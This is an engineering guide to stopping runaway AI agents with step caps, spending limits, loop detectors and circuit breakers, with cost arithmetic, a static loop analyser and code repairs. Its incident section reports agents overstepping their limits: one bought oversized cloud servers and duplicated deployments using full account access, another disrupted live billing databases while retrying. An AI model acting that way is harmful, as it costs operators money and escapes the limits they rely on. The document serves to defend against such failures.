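# Stopping runaway AI agents: loop detection, spending caps and circuit breakers

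## What a runaway agent is and why an ordinary circuit breaker misses it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, calls the model, runs its tools and can stop the run. Programmers use agents to repair code, and companies use them to handle support tickets, often with nobody watching each action. A runaway run is one that keeps using resources with little or no chance of advancing its task. Often nothing crashes, so the bill keeps growing while the model answers every call and the tools return results.

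Engineers can use caps and detectors to control runaway agents. A cap is a preset limit on the steps, time or money a run may use. A detector monitors the run for signs that it is stuck. Either can trigger a circuit breaker, which stops further calls and allows them again only after a check. The name comes from an older safeguard in server software, which would let many runaway runs continue if applied to agents unchanged.

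### The agent cycle and its bill

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from fixed instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a directory. The harness carries out the tool call, appends its output (the observation) to the prompt, and calls the model again. A step is one model call and any tool calls it leads to. A run is all the steps from request to final answer, and the trajectory is the record of those steps.

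In the basic design, the cycle ends only when the model returns a message with no tool call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which searched agent programs for loops without an effective limit, points out that this kind of exit sets no fixed bound because it depends on the model's output.

Model providers bill by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $20 per million output tokens, which it writes. Input still makes up most of an agent's bill, because the model keeps nothing between calls and the harness has to supply the whole history again at every step. OpenAI describes each text request to its models as independent and stateless. It will store the history on its servers, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input on every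 call.

Suppose the first prompt holds *s* tokens and each step adds *k* tokens, made up of the model's tool call and the observation. Step *i* then reads *s* + (*i* − 1)*k* tokens, and a run of *n* steps reads

*n·s* + *k·n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With *s* = 10,000 and *k* = 2,000, 50 steps read 2.95 million tokens and 200 steps read 41.8 million, so four times the steps means about fourteen times the reading.

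Real runs are less regular than this, but the formula's estimates can be fairly close. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that fixed the same bug in the Ansible code base. One used 50 model calls and 2.70 million tokens, and the other used 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens. The formula gives 2.95 million and 0.44 million tokens, using values of *s* and *k* that were not fitted to this case.

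Text therefore also costs more the earlier it enters the history. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an exact identity: if part of a run adds *g* tokens to the history and *n* calls follow it, those tokens add *n·g* to the later input. A 20,000-token log file opened at step 10 of a 200-step run adds 3.8 million input tokens by the end, more than the whole 50-step run in the example.

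Prompt caching lowers the price of this rereading. The provider keeps the work of processing a prompt, and when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, it charges a reduced rate for that part. For Claude Opus 5.5 Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to write new text to the cache and $0.20 per million to read it back. Applied to the example, and leaving output tokens aside, those prices give:

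| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost if every call hits the cache |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $11.80 | $1.11 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $43.60 | $3.18 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $167.20 | $10.32 |

As Bolin writes, cache hits make the work of running the model grow linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically, but the input cost still has a quadratic term. The provider bills each cached token again on every read, at a twentieth of the uncached price, so going from 50 to 200 steps still multiplies the input cost by nine. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) broke down the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 coding tasks and found that cache reads were the largest item in every phase of the work, although one output token costs as much as reading fifty cached tokens.

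The cache discount also depends on how soon the agent makes its next call. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, counted from the start of the request that last used them. If a tool runs longer than that, the next call must write the whole history to the cache again, which at step 200 of the example costs $2.04 instead of about nine cents. An agent that checks on a slow job every six minutes incurs this charge at every check. Very long prompts can also carry a surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double the input price for the entire request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens, which the example reaches at step 133.

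Context compression, which providers call compaction, shortens the history itself. When the prompt passes a threshold, the model writes a summary that replaces the older messages. The default threshold in Anthropic's *Compaction* is 150,000 input tokens. With that threshold and 2,000-token summaries, the 200-step example reads about 16 million tokens instead of 41.8 million, and over a longer run the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), an agent that processed five support tickets read 109,269 input tokens over 17 calls without compression. With two compressions it read 69,095, including the tokens read to write the summaries.

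Trimming an agent's history can reduce cost much less than it reduces tokens. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports that trimming cut input tokens by 39.9–59.7% but cost by only 21.1–35.9%, presumably because trimming takes model calls and much of the removed text would have cost little to reread. In *RevengeBench* (2026), where GPT-5 agents worked out the strategies of game-playing programs, compression kept the cost per step from climbing steadily and held it flat, but reduced the total cost by only 11–22%.

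Context compression lets a stuck agent run longer. Without compression, the agent eventually fills the model's input limit and has to stop, so compression removes a crude safeguard. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) found that compressed and uncompressed sessions used the same number of tokens overall, but the compressed ones took 14% more model time because the agent kept working on tasks it would otherwise have abandoned when it ran out of context. Some of the extra work was useful, since the cost per solved task fell by 13%.

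### The original circuit breaker

Michael Nygard popularised the circuit breaker in *Release It!*, and *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) gives a short worked version. When a program stops responding to calls over a network, its callers tie up their own resources waiting for timeouts and may then fail too. A circuit breaker addresses this problem by wrapping calls to the program that might fail, and it has three states.

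In the closed state, calls pass through and the breaker counts failures. Fowler's example opens the breaker after five failures and resets the count to zero on any success. In the open state, the breaker returns an error without making the call, so the caller doesn't have to wait and the struggling server has less load. After an interval, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. It closes if the trial succeeds and otherwise starts the wait again. Variants differ mainly in how they count failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a set period, and Fowler suggests tripping on a failure rate of, say, 50%, or using a threshold of 10 for timeouts but 3 for connection failures.

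Now put this breaker between an agent and its tools. The agent searches a code base for a function that does not exist, and the search tool returns an empty list, which is the correct answer. The model asks for the same search again. Every empty list counts as a success and resets the failure count, so after five hundred searches the breaker is still closed. The documentation of *tool-loop-guard* on docs.rs, a small library for catching repeated tool calls, makes the same point and adds that a deadline does not help either, because each single call is fast. (A deadline on the whole run would help.)

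Coding agents see failing tests all the time in ordinary work, and five in a row before a fix is not unusual. A breaker that counted failing tests as well as timeouts could therefore stop an agent that is working normally. The original breaker is still worth having because it catches an agent that keeps retrying a server that is down.

A circuit breaker's recovery mechanism suits agents no better than its counting does. The half-open state makes sense for a server, which may recover while its callers wait, but a stuck agent still has the history that led the model to repeat itself. A trial step after the pause will probably produce more of the same unless somebody has changed the instructions or added information. A breaker also belongs to a dependency that many callers share, so a harness that opened the breaker on the model's interface because one agent was looping would halt every other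 agent that used the model. The harness therefore needs to monitor each agent run separately, tracking how many steps it has taken, what it has spent, which calls it has repeated, and whether anything in the task has changed.

### Five patterns of runaway

The simplest pattern is exact repetition, in which the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same observation. The *tool-loop-guard* documentation calls repeated calls the most common failure of a confused agent, but gives no figures. Bai and colleagues measured a looser kind of repetition, returning to the same file. When they ran an agent several times on one task, the expensive runs viewed and edited the same files again much more often than the cheap ones. Yet on the 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved, about half of the more expensive models' file actions also returned to a file the agent had already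 handled. Returning to a file is therefore normal in successful work, and a useful definition of a repeat has to include the observation, because rereading a file after editing it returns something new.

In an alternating loop, an agent cycles between two or more actions. For example, it applies an edit, sees one test fail, reverts the edit, sees another test fail, and applies the edit again. Two agents can also create this loop by handing a task back and forth. A check for consecutive duplicates misses the loop because no action immediately repeats.

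An agent can also make no progress without repeating itself. It may reword a search forty times or open one plausible file after another, and get a new result each time. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight models failed than on the tasks that all eight solved. The excess was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. They suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop. Some of the excess may have been reasonable effort on harder problems, but that doesn't easily explain a fourfold difference between models on the same tasks. Hou and colleagues exclude this pattern from their search because it can't be detected from an agent's source code.

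Sub-agents multiply when a harness lets an agent start further agents. Each has its own history and perhaps its own step cap, so each looks moderate on its own. If every agent starts three others, down to four levels below the first, there are 121 agents. At 50 steps each, with the token counts from the earlier example, they read 357 million tokens in total without any agent exceeding its cap.

Finally, an agent may keep working after it has finished the task. Sepidband and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Haiku 4.5 model on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. They found that the agent used about two-thirds of its tokens after the first substantive edit, on rereading files, inspecting changes and running tests. Some of this work is useful, because the first edit may be wrong and testing can reveal that. But when they gave the agent an explicit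 check for completion and a more compact view of the code, it used less than half the tokens with no significant change in the share of issues it resolved. Stopping this kind of run may lose nothing, provided the harness keeps the finished work.

### A cap guarantees a stop, a detector estimates

A step cap ends a run after a fixed number of steps, whatever the model writes, as long as the harness enforces the cap and every path through the program goes through the step counter. But the cap doesn't measure progress on the task. A cap of 50 stops an agent that has been looping since step 5 only after 45 wasted steps, and it also stops an agent that is one step from a fix.

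A detector uses the agent's trajectory to estimate whether further steps would achieve anything. It might stop an agent at step 8 if the agent keeps repeating its searches. It can also miss a stuck run or cause a false halt, stopping a run that would have succeeded at an acceptable cost. Better detectors make fewer of these errors but can't eliminate them, because an agent that has failed to find a file in 40 searches sometimes finds it on the next one.

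The size of the bill also doesn't show whether a run is stuck. In Bai and colleagues' data, the highest token count among runs of the same task was about twice the lowest on average, and up to thirty times the lowest in extreme cases. The models' forecasts of their own token use tended to be too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate forecaster, but its predictions before a coding task began were still off by 144,000 tokens on average for GPT-5.4. A cap low enough to catch every runaway early will therefore halt some runs that were about to succeed. A harness with a good detector still needs a cap, because nothing else is certain to stop a stuck run that the detector misses.

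## Learn from documented runaway runs and bills

Companies that lose money to a looping agent have little reason to announce it, so there is little public documentation. It consists of bug reports from users of open-source software, a few incident reports and news stories, and posts by people who received the bill or saw the charges rising.

### A catalogue of overspending

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected the bug reports and counted 63 confirmed incidents in 21 open-source projects, as groundwork for testing a spending cap. Khan started from agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity. Each project also needed either a setting for a budget or token limit, or a bug report with runaway cost in the title.

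Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit". Khan kept a report if it gave a dollar loss or an inflated token count, described a specific failure mechanism, or showed that the project's maintainers had acknowledged the problem. This left 110 entries: the 63 confirmed incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

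A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, classified the entries again and gave 89.4% of them the same label. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.837, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the four labels the raters used (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request) do not match the division that produces the count of 63. The two bug labels alone cover 82 entries. The count of 63 therefore depends more on Khan's own judgement than a reader would assume from the kappa, and Khan warns that the distinction between incidents and feature requests is the weakest in the scheme.

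Khan also sorted all 110 entries into eight groups by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | Software keeps repeating a call that does not succeed |
| Cost observability | 22 | Users cannot see accurately what a run costs |
| Context amplification | 13 | The prompt keeps growing |
| Storage amplification | 13 | Stored data multiplies and raises the cost |
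| Missing budget control | 12 | The framework has no limit on total spending, or the limit silently stops working |
| Delegation | 11 | Several agents draw on one budget at once and together exceed it |
| Dropped settings | 6 | The framework discards options meant for the model provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | An image enters the prompt as text and inflates it |

Retry loops are the largest group but make up only a quarter of the entries. The counts are rough, because a second rater who grouped the entries independently reached only moderate agreement with the first (kappa 0.44), and the raters reliably identified only the cost observability and media groups. Even so, a detector of repeated calls would probably not help with most of the catalogue. In one entry from the Mastra framework, a single call to a model that was monitoring the agent read up to 2 million tokens. A step cap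 would count that as one step at most. The cost observability group is a problem for spend caps, because a cap that relies on a faulty meter will stop the run too late.

In two entries, Claude Code compressed its history over and over. One user spent $235 in four days this way, or about $59 a day, which is low enough that someone could mistake it for heavy use. Anthropic patched the bug behind that report within two days. The second entry refers to at least ten similar reports that users filed between August and December 2025.

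Some of the projects did have limits. In another Mastra entry, the token limiter did not run on every iteration of the loop, so the run could pass the limit between checks. Pydantic AI, another framework, had the opposite problem. Its default token limit stopped a legitimate run, a multi-agent example from its own documentation.

The catalogue shows that overspending recurs across independently written projects. It can't show how often, because Khan picked projects partly for having such reports. It also leaves out closed products and reports in languages other than English. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems, read 186 of their 3,461 bug reports, and found possible cases in 12 projects. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to the projects originally selected. But only one person coded those reports, and the number of affected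 projects doesn't measure the share of runs that overspend.

Khan found no case in which anything prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. Bug trackers would be expected to show this even if caps work, since a user whose cap stopped a loop at $5 has little to report. The dating is also unclear, because Khan describes two rounds of collection, in the summer and autumn of 2025, which supplied 109 entries, yet dates 15 entries to 2026.

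Most of the losses are modest. The largest, about $2,150 for one user, dominates the total. The bills that reached the news are bigger, which is probably why they were reported.

### The accounting agent

The most expensive case with a traceable source comes from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026) reports on how companies use and attack AI systems. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the incident in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

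A global financial-services company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent reached a corrupted null value (a field with no usable data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions because the company had given it write access to its billing databases.

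These figures work out to more than four calls a second and about $3.30 a call. At the Claude Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million input tokens, a model call would need more than 800,000 uncached input tokens to cost that much. Nobody has published which model the agent used or what it was calling, so some of the money may have gone to paid services other than the model. If so, a token cap would not have covered the whole bill, and the company would have needed a spending cap covering every paid service.

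An ordinary circuit breaker might have opened here, because the trouble began with a tool that returned errors. But it would have blocked only the formatting tool and given the agent a different error, and the agent had already responded to the first error by trying harder.

Churchill proposes that the harness check a cumulative budget and a limit on the rate of calls before each paid call. In Churchill's illustration, the agent stops at call 200, by which point it would have spent about $670 at the average price. But an agent working correctly through a large ledger might also need far more than 200 calls. A limit on attempts per record would fit this task better. After five failed corrections, say, the harness would set the record aside for a person and let the agent go on to the next one, so a single bad field would not run up a $50,000 bill or stop the rest of the reconciliation.

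Mandiant investigates incidents professionally, which makes the story more credible. But the published accounts do not name the company, so outsiders can't check the bill or the sequence of calls. Churchill, whose firm runs agents, relies on those accounts and adds no new evidence.

### Servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes how an agent tried to join it on 9 May 2026. The agent introduced itself in a public request, said its user wanted an index of the network, and asked an administrator to do the registration for it. It mentioned a deadline the following week, when its key for the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. DN42's members told it to read the registration guide.

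InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the key gave the agent full access to the operator's AWS account. The agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case of failure. DN42's members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The agent then applied its deployment template repeatedly, duplicating the whole set-up. The operator found out about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

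A token cap would not have prevented this, because the money went on servers and network services. An agent can order a server with one short tool call, and AWS then charges by the hour whether or not the agent takes another step. Halting the agent would therefore not have ended the spending unless somebody also shut the servers down.

A repetition detector might have caught part of it, since the agent kept reapplying its template. A detector that looked only at the command might have stopped the agent at the second or third copy. One that required identical observations would have missed the repeats, because each deployment creates new servers with new identifiers. Neither would have prevented the first set of oversized servers, which the agent requested because it misjudged what the task needed.

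The missing control was a restriction on what the agent could buy. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, recommends account rules that refuse to launch expensive types of server. Such a rule would have rejected the agent's first order with an error. Schmidt also recommends an alert whenever someone launches a large server. AWS logs a launch within minutes, but its budget alerts rely on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. Schmidt documented another case, with no runaway agent, in which a budget alert would have been just as late. Thieves used a small agency's stolen access keys to run up $14,000 of model calls in a single day.

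A ban on large servers could also block legitimate work. This would rarely affect an agent whose job fits on a $5 server, and if an agent does need a large machine, its operator could approve that one purchase.

Lan Tian followed the agent from DN42's side and published chat logs, edited for formatting and relevance. The account is therefore good evidence of how the agent behaved in public, but weaker evidence of the bill, which only the operator and AWS could see directly. One DN42 member thought the first request didn't read like an agent's work and suspected a scam. Members also played with the agent after it arrived, and Lan Tian devotes a section to wasting its outgoing AWS traffic, so their interference may have added to the bill.

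### A spend cap that acted four days late

Gemini Deep Research Max is a Google agent that does research in many steps and writes a report. It runs on Google's servers, so the customer doesn't control the harness. In a post on Google's developer forum, *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, one user describes trying a preview version in spring 2026 on a document of about 65,000 tokens.

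The user first set a spend cap of €1. The job failed within half an hour and showed no token use, so the user raised the cap to €8 and tried again. That job also reported an error and no usage. After one more attempt, the user gave up and turned off the access key. Four days later, Google emailed the user that it had paused the service because of the spend cap. By then the account was €138 overdue, and the billing page showed more than 26 million input tokens. Google's support staff agreed to a partial refund, but the user still owed about €18, on top of the €8 already in the account.

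The user believes that one of the failed jobs kept running for 92 hours, repeatedly reading the document. The token count is consistent with this, since 26 million tokens would cover the document 400 times, or once every 14 minutes. But the user could not see inside the job, and the billing page may have shown old usage late. Other users replied that their Deep Research jobs had also run on without finishing, and one reported paying for them. The evidence is therefore one customer's first-hand account and these replies, with no technical explanation from Google.

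The cap failed because it depended on usage figures that arrived far later than the ten minutes or so the user had expected. A deadline would not have needed those figures. According to Google's documentation, as cited by the user, a report takes 20 to 60 minutes, so Google could have ended every job after two hours, twice the longest expected time. If the spending was spread evenly over the 92 hours, that deadline would have limited this bill to about €3. Google would have had to enforce it on its own servers, because the user had already seen the job fail and had no sign that anything was still running.

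### The $47,000 story

In the best-known story of a runaway bill, four agents working together ran in a loop for eleven days and cost $47,000. Articles about controlling agents' costs often repeat it, usually as established fact, but the retellings go back to a single post by Teja Kusireddy. The weekly costs in that post do not add up to $47,000 or fit a run of eleven days.

There may be an innocent explanation, such as the total including other spending on the project or the loop running for only part of the period. In either case, the loop would have cost less than the headline figure, but readers can't tell from the post how much less.

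The amount is plausible. Spread over eleven days, $47,000 comes to $178 an hour, close to the $167 that the earlier example of a 200-step run costs without caching, so agents that started one such run every hour could have spent roughly that much. But the total is undocumented, which makes the story poor evidence for setting any particular limit. It better illustrates why agents that work together need a cap on their combined spending.

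### Which control fits which case

The runs spent money at very different rates. The accounting agent spent about $50,000 in less than an hour, and the DN42 agent about $270 an hour. The Claude Code loop cost roughly $2.50 an hour, and the Deep Research job €1.50 an hour. An hourly spending alarm set high enough to allow ordinary work would have caught the first two, if its spending data was current, but missed the others. To stop the slow loops, the harness needs a limit on total cost or total time.

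The table leaves out how much each control would disturb normal work, which depends on the tasks an operator usually runs.

| Case | Control that would have stopped it | Control that could have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code compression loop: $235 in four days | A cap on total spending, or a limit on how often a run may compress its history | A detector that looks only for repeated tool calls |
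| Accounting agent: about $50,000 in under an hour | A limit on attempts per record, backed by a spend cap checked before every paid call | A billing alert that arrives after the hour is over |
| DN42 scan: $6,531, later $1,894 | An account rule that refuses large servers | A token cap; also a repetition detector, which could at best have prevented the duplicates |
| Deep Research: €138 overdue on an €8 cap | A deadline that Google enforces on its own servers | A spend cap that relies on late usage figures |
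| Four agents: reportedly $47,000 | A cap on the agents' combined spending, if the loop happened as described | A separate cap for each agent, if the caps add up to more than the operator can afford |

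## Find unbounded loops in the code and limit steps and time

Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overspending, and a developer can often find them before deployment by tracing every path in the code that leads back to a model call and checking what ends it. Some loops end only when the model stops requesting tools or its output passes a parser. Neither condition limits the number of passes or the time they take, so these loops also need a step or time limit that is checked on every pass.

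The check is harder than it sounds because the developer's own code often contains no visible loop. The developer registers a tool in one file, and the framework's code calls the tool and sends the result back to the model. Two agents that can hand a task to each other also form a loop, even though neither agent's definition contains a `while` or a `for`.

### How IAL-Scan searches

Hou and colleagues built an analyser, IAL-Scan, that automates this search. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", a cycle of model calls, tool calls or agent runs that no effective limit stops. IAL-Scan analyses Python source code without running it and accounts for the conventions of eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

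It first extracts each project's loops and retry handlers, calls to models and tools, changes to stored state (such as adding a message to the history), and exits and limits. It then adds the hidden calls that the framework makes, such as when a model's request triggers a tool that the developer registered elsewhere.

IAL-Scan uses these facts to build a graph whose arrows show what can lead to what. It then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where each node can reach every other. This finds a cycle whether the developer wrote it as a loop, a function that calls itself, a retry after an error or a handoff between agents. IAL-Scan keeps a cycle if an agent can enter it and the cycle either reaches a costly call or makes the stored state grow. It drops ordinary loops, such as those that page through a list of results.

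For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what determines whether it repeats, which might be a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A framework's default limit counts if it applies to that path, but a limit that is only near the loop doesn't. Finally, a language model reads the relevant code for each case and can dismiss cases but can't add new ones.

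### What it found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, leaving out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers then reviewed each report by hand and confirmed 68 defects in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The loops in the six false alarms did have limits, but in places that are hard to trace, such as a counter outside the loop body.

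| Defect pattern | Defects | Projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls that continue for as long as the model requests them | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents with no limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 | 8 |
| Message that re-enters the agent and starts it again | 7 | 2 |
| Agent that a runner, another agent or an evaluator restarts | 5 | 4 |

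A planner in the LiteRAG project, for example, asks the model for a plan and retries the request until the reply parses. The code discards parser errors. A later check can also reject a plan that parsed and send the program back to the same model call. If the model keeps making the same formatting mistake, nothing in this code stops the requests.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but that is a minimum, because nobody searched the other projects by a second method. The reviewers confirmed the defects by reading code, so their count shows how many loops could run away but doesn't measure how often any of them has.

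For comparison, Hou and colleagues gave the same task to Codex, also running GPT-5.5, allowing it 180 seconds for each of the 264 projects that had candidates. Codex found 50 of the 68 defects, but roughly six in ten of its 140 alerts were false. It used about 142,000 tokens per project, compared with 4,200 for IAL-Scan.

This comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 defects are the ones it had found, so it could not miss any. Codex also hit the time or error limit in 75 projects. When the researchers checked the alerts raised only by Codex or a simpler file-by-file prompt, they confirmed seven defects that IAL-Scan had missed. A developer checking one project can give a coding agent far more than three minutes, so it may well do better than these figures suggest.

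That developer could also skip IAL-Scan's final filter. In three runs with the same settings, the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed defects. The candidates average fewer than two per affected project, so the developer could read them all quickly and not lose any defects to the filter.

IAL-Scan doesn't cover all languages and frameworks, and it has trouble with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on the meaning of a text. Most importantly, it can't detect whether a run is making progress. An agent capped at 200 steps can pass the check and still use 195 of them to reword the same search.

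### Repairing a loop that only the model can end

One of the confirmed defects is in bisheng, an open-source project, in a function that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. In simplified form, with new variable names, it looks like this:

```python
1   reason = None
2   while reason is None or reason == "tool_calls":
3       reply = call_model(history)
4       reason = reply.finish_reason
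5       for call in reply.tool_calls:
6           if call.name == "$web_search":
7               history.append(reply)
8               history.append(tool_message(call))
9           else:
10              break
11  return reply
```

Line 1 ensures the loop starts. Line 2 repeats it while the latest reply has no finish reason or has one that indicates a tool request. Line 3 makes the costly call, which sends the whole history each time. Line 4 takes the finish reason from the reply, so the model's output determines whether the loop continues.

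Lines 5 to 8 add each requested web search to the history, which makes the next call more expensive. Line 10 exits only the inner `for` loop. If the model's first request is for some other tool, the history stays the same and line 3 sends the same prompt again. The function reaches line 11 only when a reply has a different finish reason.

A repaired version counts the calls and keeps a deadline:

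```python
deadline = time.monotonic() + 120
for attempt in range(10):
    time_left = deadline - time.monotonic()
    if time_left <= 0:
        raise LimitReached("time", history)
    reply = call_model(history, timeout=time_left)
    if reply.finish_reason != "tool_calls":
        return reply
    if any(c.name != "$web_search" for c in reply.tool_calls):
        return reply      # the caller handles other tools
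    history.append(reply)
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        history.append(tool_message(call))
raise LimitReached("calls", history)
```

The function now makes at most ten model calls, whatever the model returns. It doesn't start a call after two minutes, and each call gets only the remaining time. It returns requests for other tools to the caller instead of sending the same prompt again. The error includes the history, so the caller can keep the completed searches. Ten calls and two minutes are placeholders, since the right values depend on how long successful runs take.

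A developer can test a repair like this without paying for model calls by replacing the model with a stub, a few lines of code that return the same reply every time. One stub should always request a web search, and another should always return text that doesn't parse. If the agent has a reviewer, a third should reject every draft. Each run should end with a limit error. If a run never ends, the code has an unbounded loop.

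### Why an inner limit does not bound the outer loop

Suppose that one agent writes a draft and another reviews it:

```python
while not approved:
    draft = run(writer, max_turns=10)
    approved = run(reviewer, draft, max_turns=3)
```

Both agents have a step cap, so one pass takes at most 13 steps. But each call to `run` starts a new counter, and nothing counts the passes. If the reviewer rejects 100 drafts, the program can take 1,300 steps without either agent exceeding its cap. IAL-Scan treats the outer cycle as unbounded.

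Replacing the `while` with a loop of at most three attempts limits the total to 39 steps. Alternatively, both agents can share one step counter for the whole run. This suits drafts of uneven difficulty, because a hard draft can use the steps that an easy one did not need.

Claude Code has a version of this problem in which the outer loop is an agent. A developer can set a turn limit for a sub-agent. When the sub-agent reaches it, Claude Code marks the output as partial and the main agent can resume the sub-agent, which Anthropic describes as starting a new run. Resuming helps when the sub-agent was close to finishing, but it lets the main agent's model decide how many more runs the sub-agent gets, so the main agent needs a limit too.

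Even a limit on the main agent may reset. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the toolkit for building programs on Claude Code, a user can send more messages while the agent works. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the SDK starts a new turn for it and resets the count. This is reasonable when a person is typing, but a program that sends the messages needs its own limit.

### What the frameworks limit by default

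The main frameworks count different things toward their limits, so the same number can allow very different amounts of work. LangChain's *Graph API overview* covers LangGraph, and OpenAI's *Running agents* covers the OpenAI Agents SDK. The OpenAI default in the table comes from the software company Tessl's copy of the version 0.6.0 reference, so a developer should check it against the installed version.

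| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Super-steps, or rounds of the workflow | 25 | It raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns, each with one model call and any tool calls | 10 | It raises an error, or returns an answer that the developer's own code supplies |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns, including the final reply | None | It ends the run with an error result that includes the cost so far |

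A LangGraph program is a graph of functions called nodes. Nodes that run one after another use separate super-steps, so an agent that alternates between a model node and a tool node completes only about twelve rounds within the default limit of 25 super-steps. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, so a workflow that runs 100 model-calling nodes at a time could make 2,500 model calls within the same limit.

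LangGraph's super-step count doesn't include the iterations of a loop inside a single node. Hou and colleagues found a loop in an NVIDIA virtual assistant that calls the model again whenever the reply is empty, adding a message that asks for real output. If a function like this runs as a LangGraph node, all its calls fall within one super-step, so the default limit never interrupts them.

According to LangChain's troubleshooting advice, an unexpected limit error probably means the graph contains a cycle, although complex graphs may reach the default limit naturally. Its example raises the limit to 1,000, which would allow the alternating agent about 500 steps. By then, the agent in the earlier example of a growing history would have read 254 million tokens. Raising the limit is sensible for a long task, but not when the cause of the error is unknown.

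Developers should also check that the limit they set takes effect. In the LangChain forum post *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that a limit of 100 worked locally but the deployed program still stopped at 25. A limit lower than intended causes false halts, and a higher one could cause a large bill. Running the stub test in the deployed environment would reveal either problem.

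In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a handoff to another agent continues the same loop, so two agents that keep passing a task back and forth share one turn limit. The SDK doesn't prevent a developer from catching the turn-limit error and starting the run again.

The Claude Agent SDK runs until the model finishes unless the developer sets a limit. A turn limit counts the final reply as a turn. In Anthropic's example, an agent runs the tests, reads two files, fixes the bug and reports the result in four turns. A limit of three would stop it after the fix but before the report, so the harness would record a failure even though the work was done.

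CrewAI can cap an agent's iterations with `max_iter`. AutoGen, in which several agents hold a conversation, has a turn limit and tests that end the conversation when an agent writes a particular message. The tests are convenient, but only the turn limit bounds the conversation's length. AutoGen projects account for 22 of the 68 defects that Hou and colleagues confirmed, second only to LangGraph with 23, so developers should set the turn limit explicitly.

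Stopping at a limit can also throw away useful work. nirgi reports in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* that LangGraph's error does not return the partial result, and a user on OpenAI's forum describes the same problem with the Agents SDK. An older LangChain guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, avoids this by giving the program the number of steps left, so it can return what it has before reaching the limit.

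### Limits on time and retries

A step cap can't stop a run while a single step hangs. If a tool waits for a server that never answers, the step count stops rising and any clock check scheduled for the end of the step never runs. The harness has to give each model call and tool call a timeout no longer than the time left for the whole run, as the repaired function does for its model calls.

Some tools can limit the time of a whole run. Docker's *Budget* describes a configuration that stops a run after ten minutes of working time and reports which limit it reached. A run-wide budget covers every agent in the run, but Docker sets none by default.

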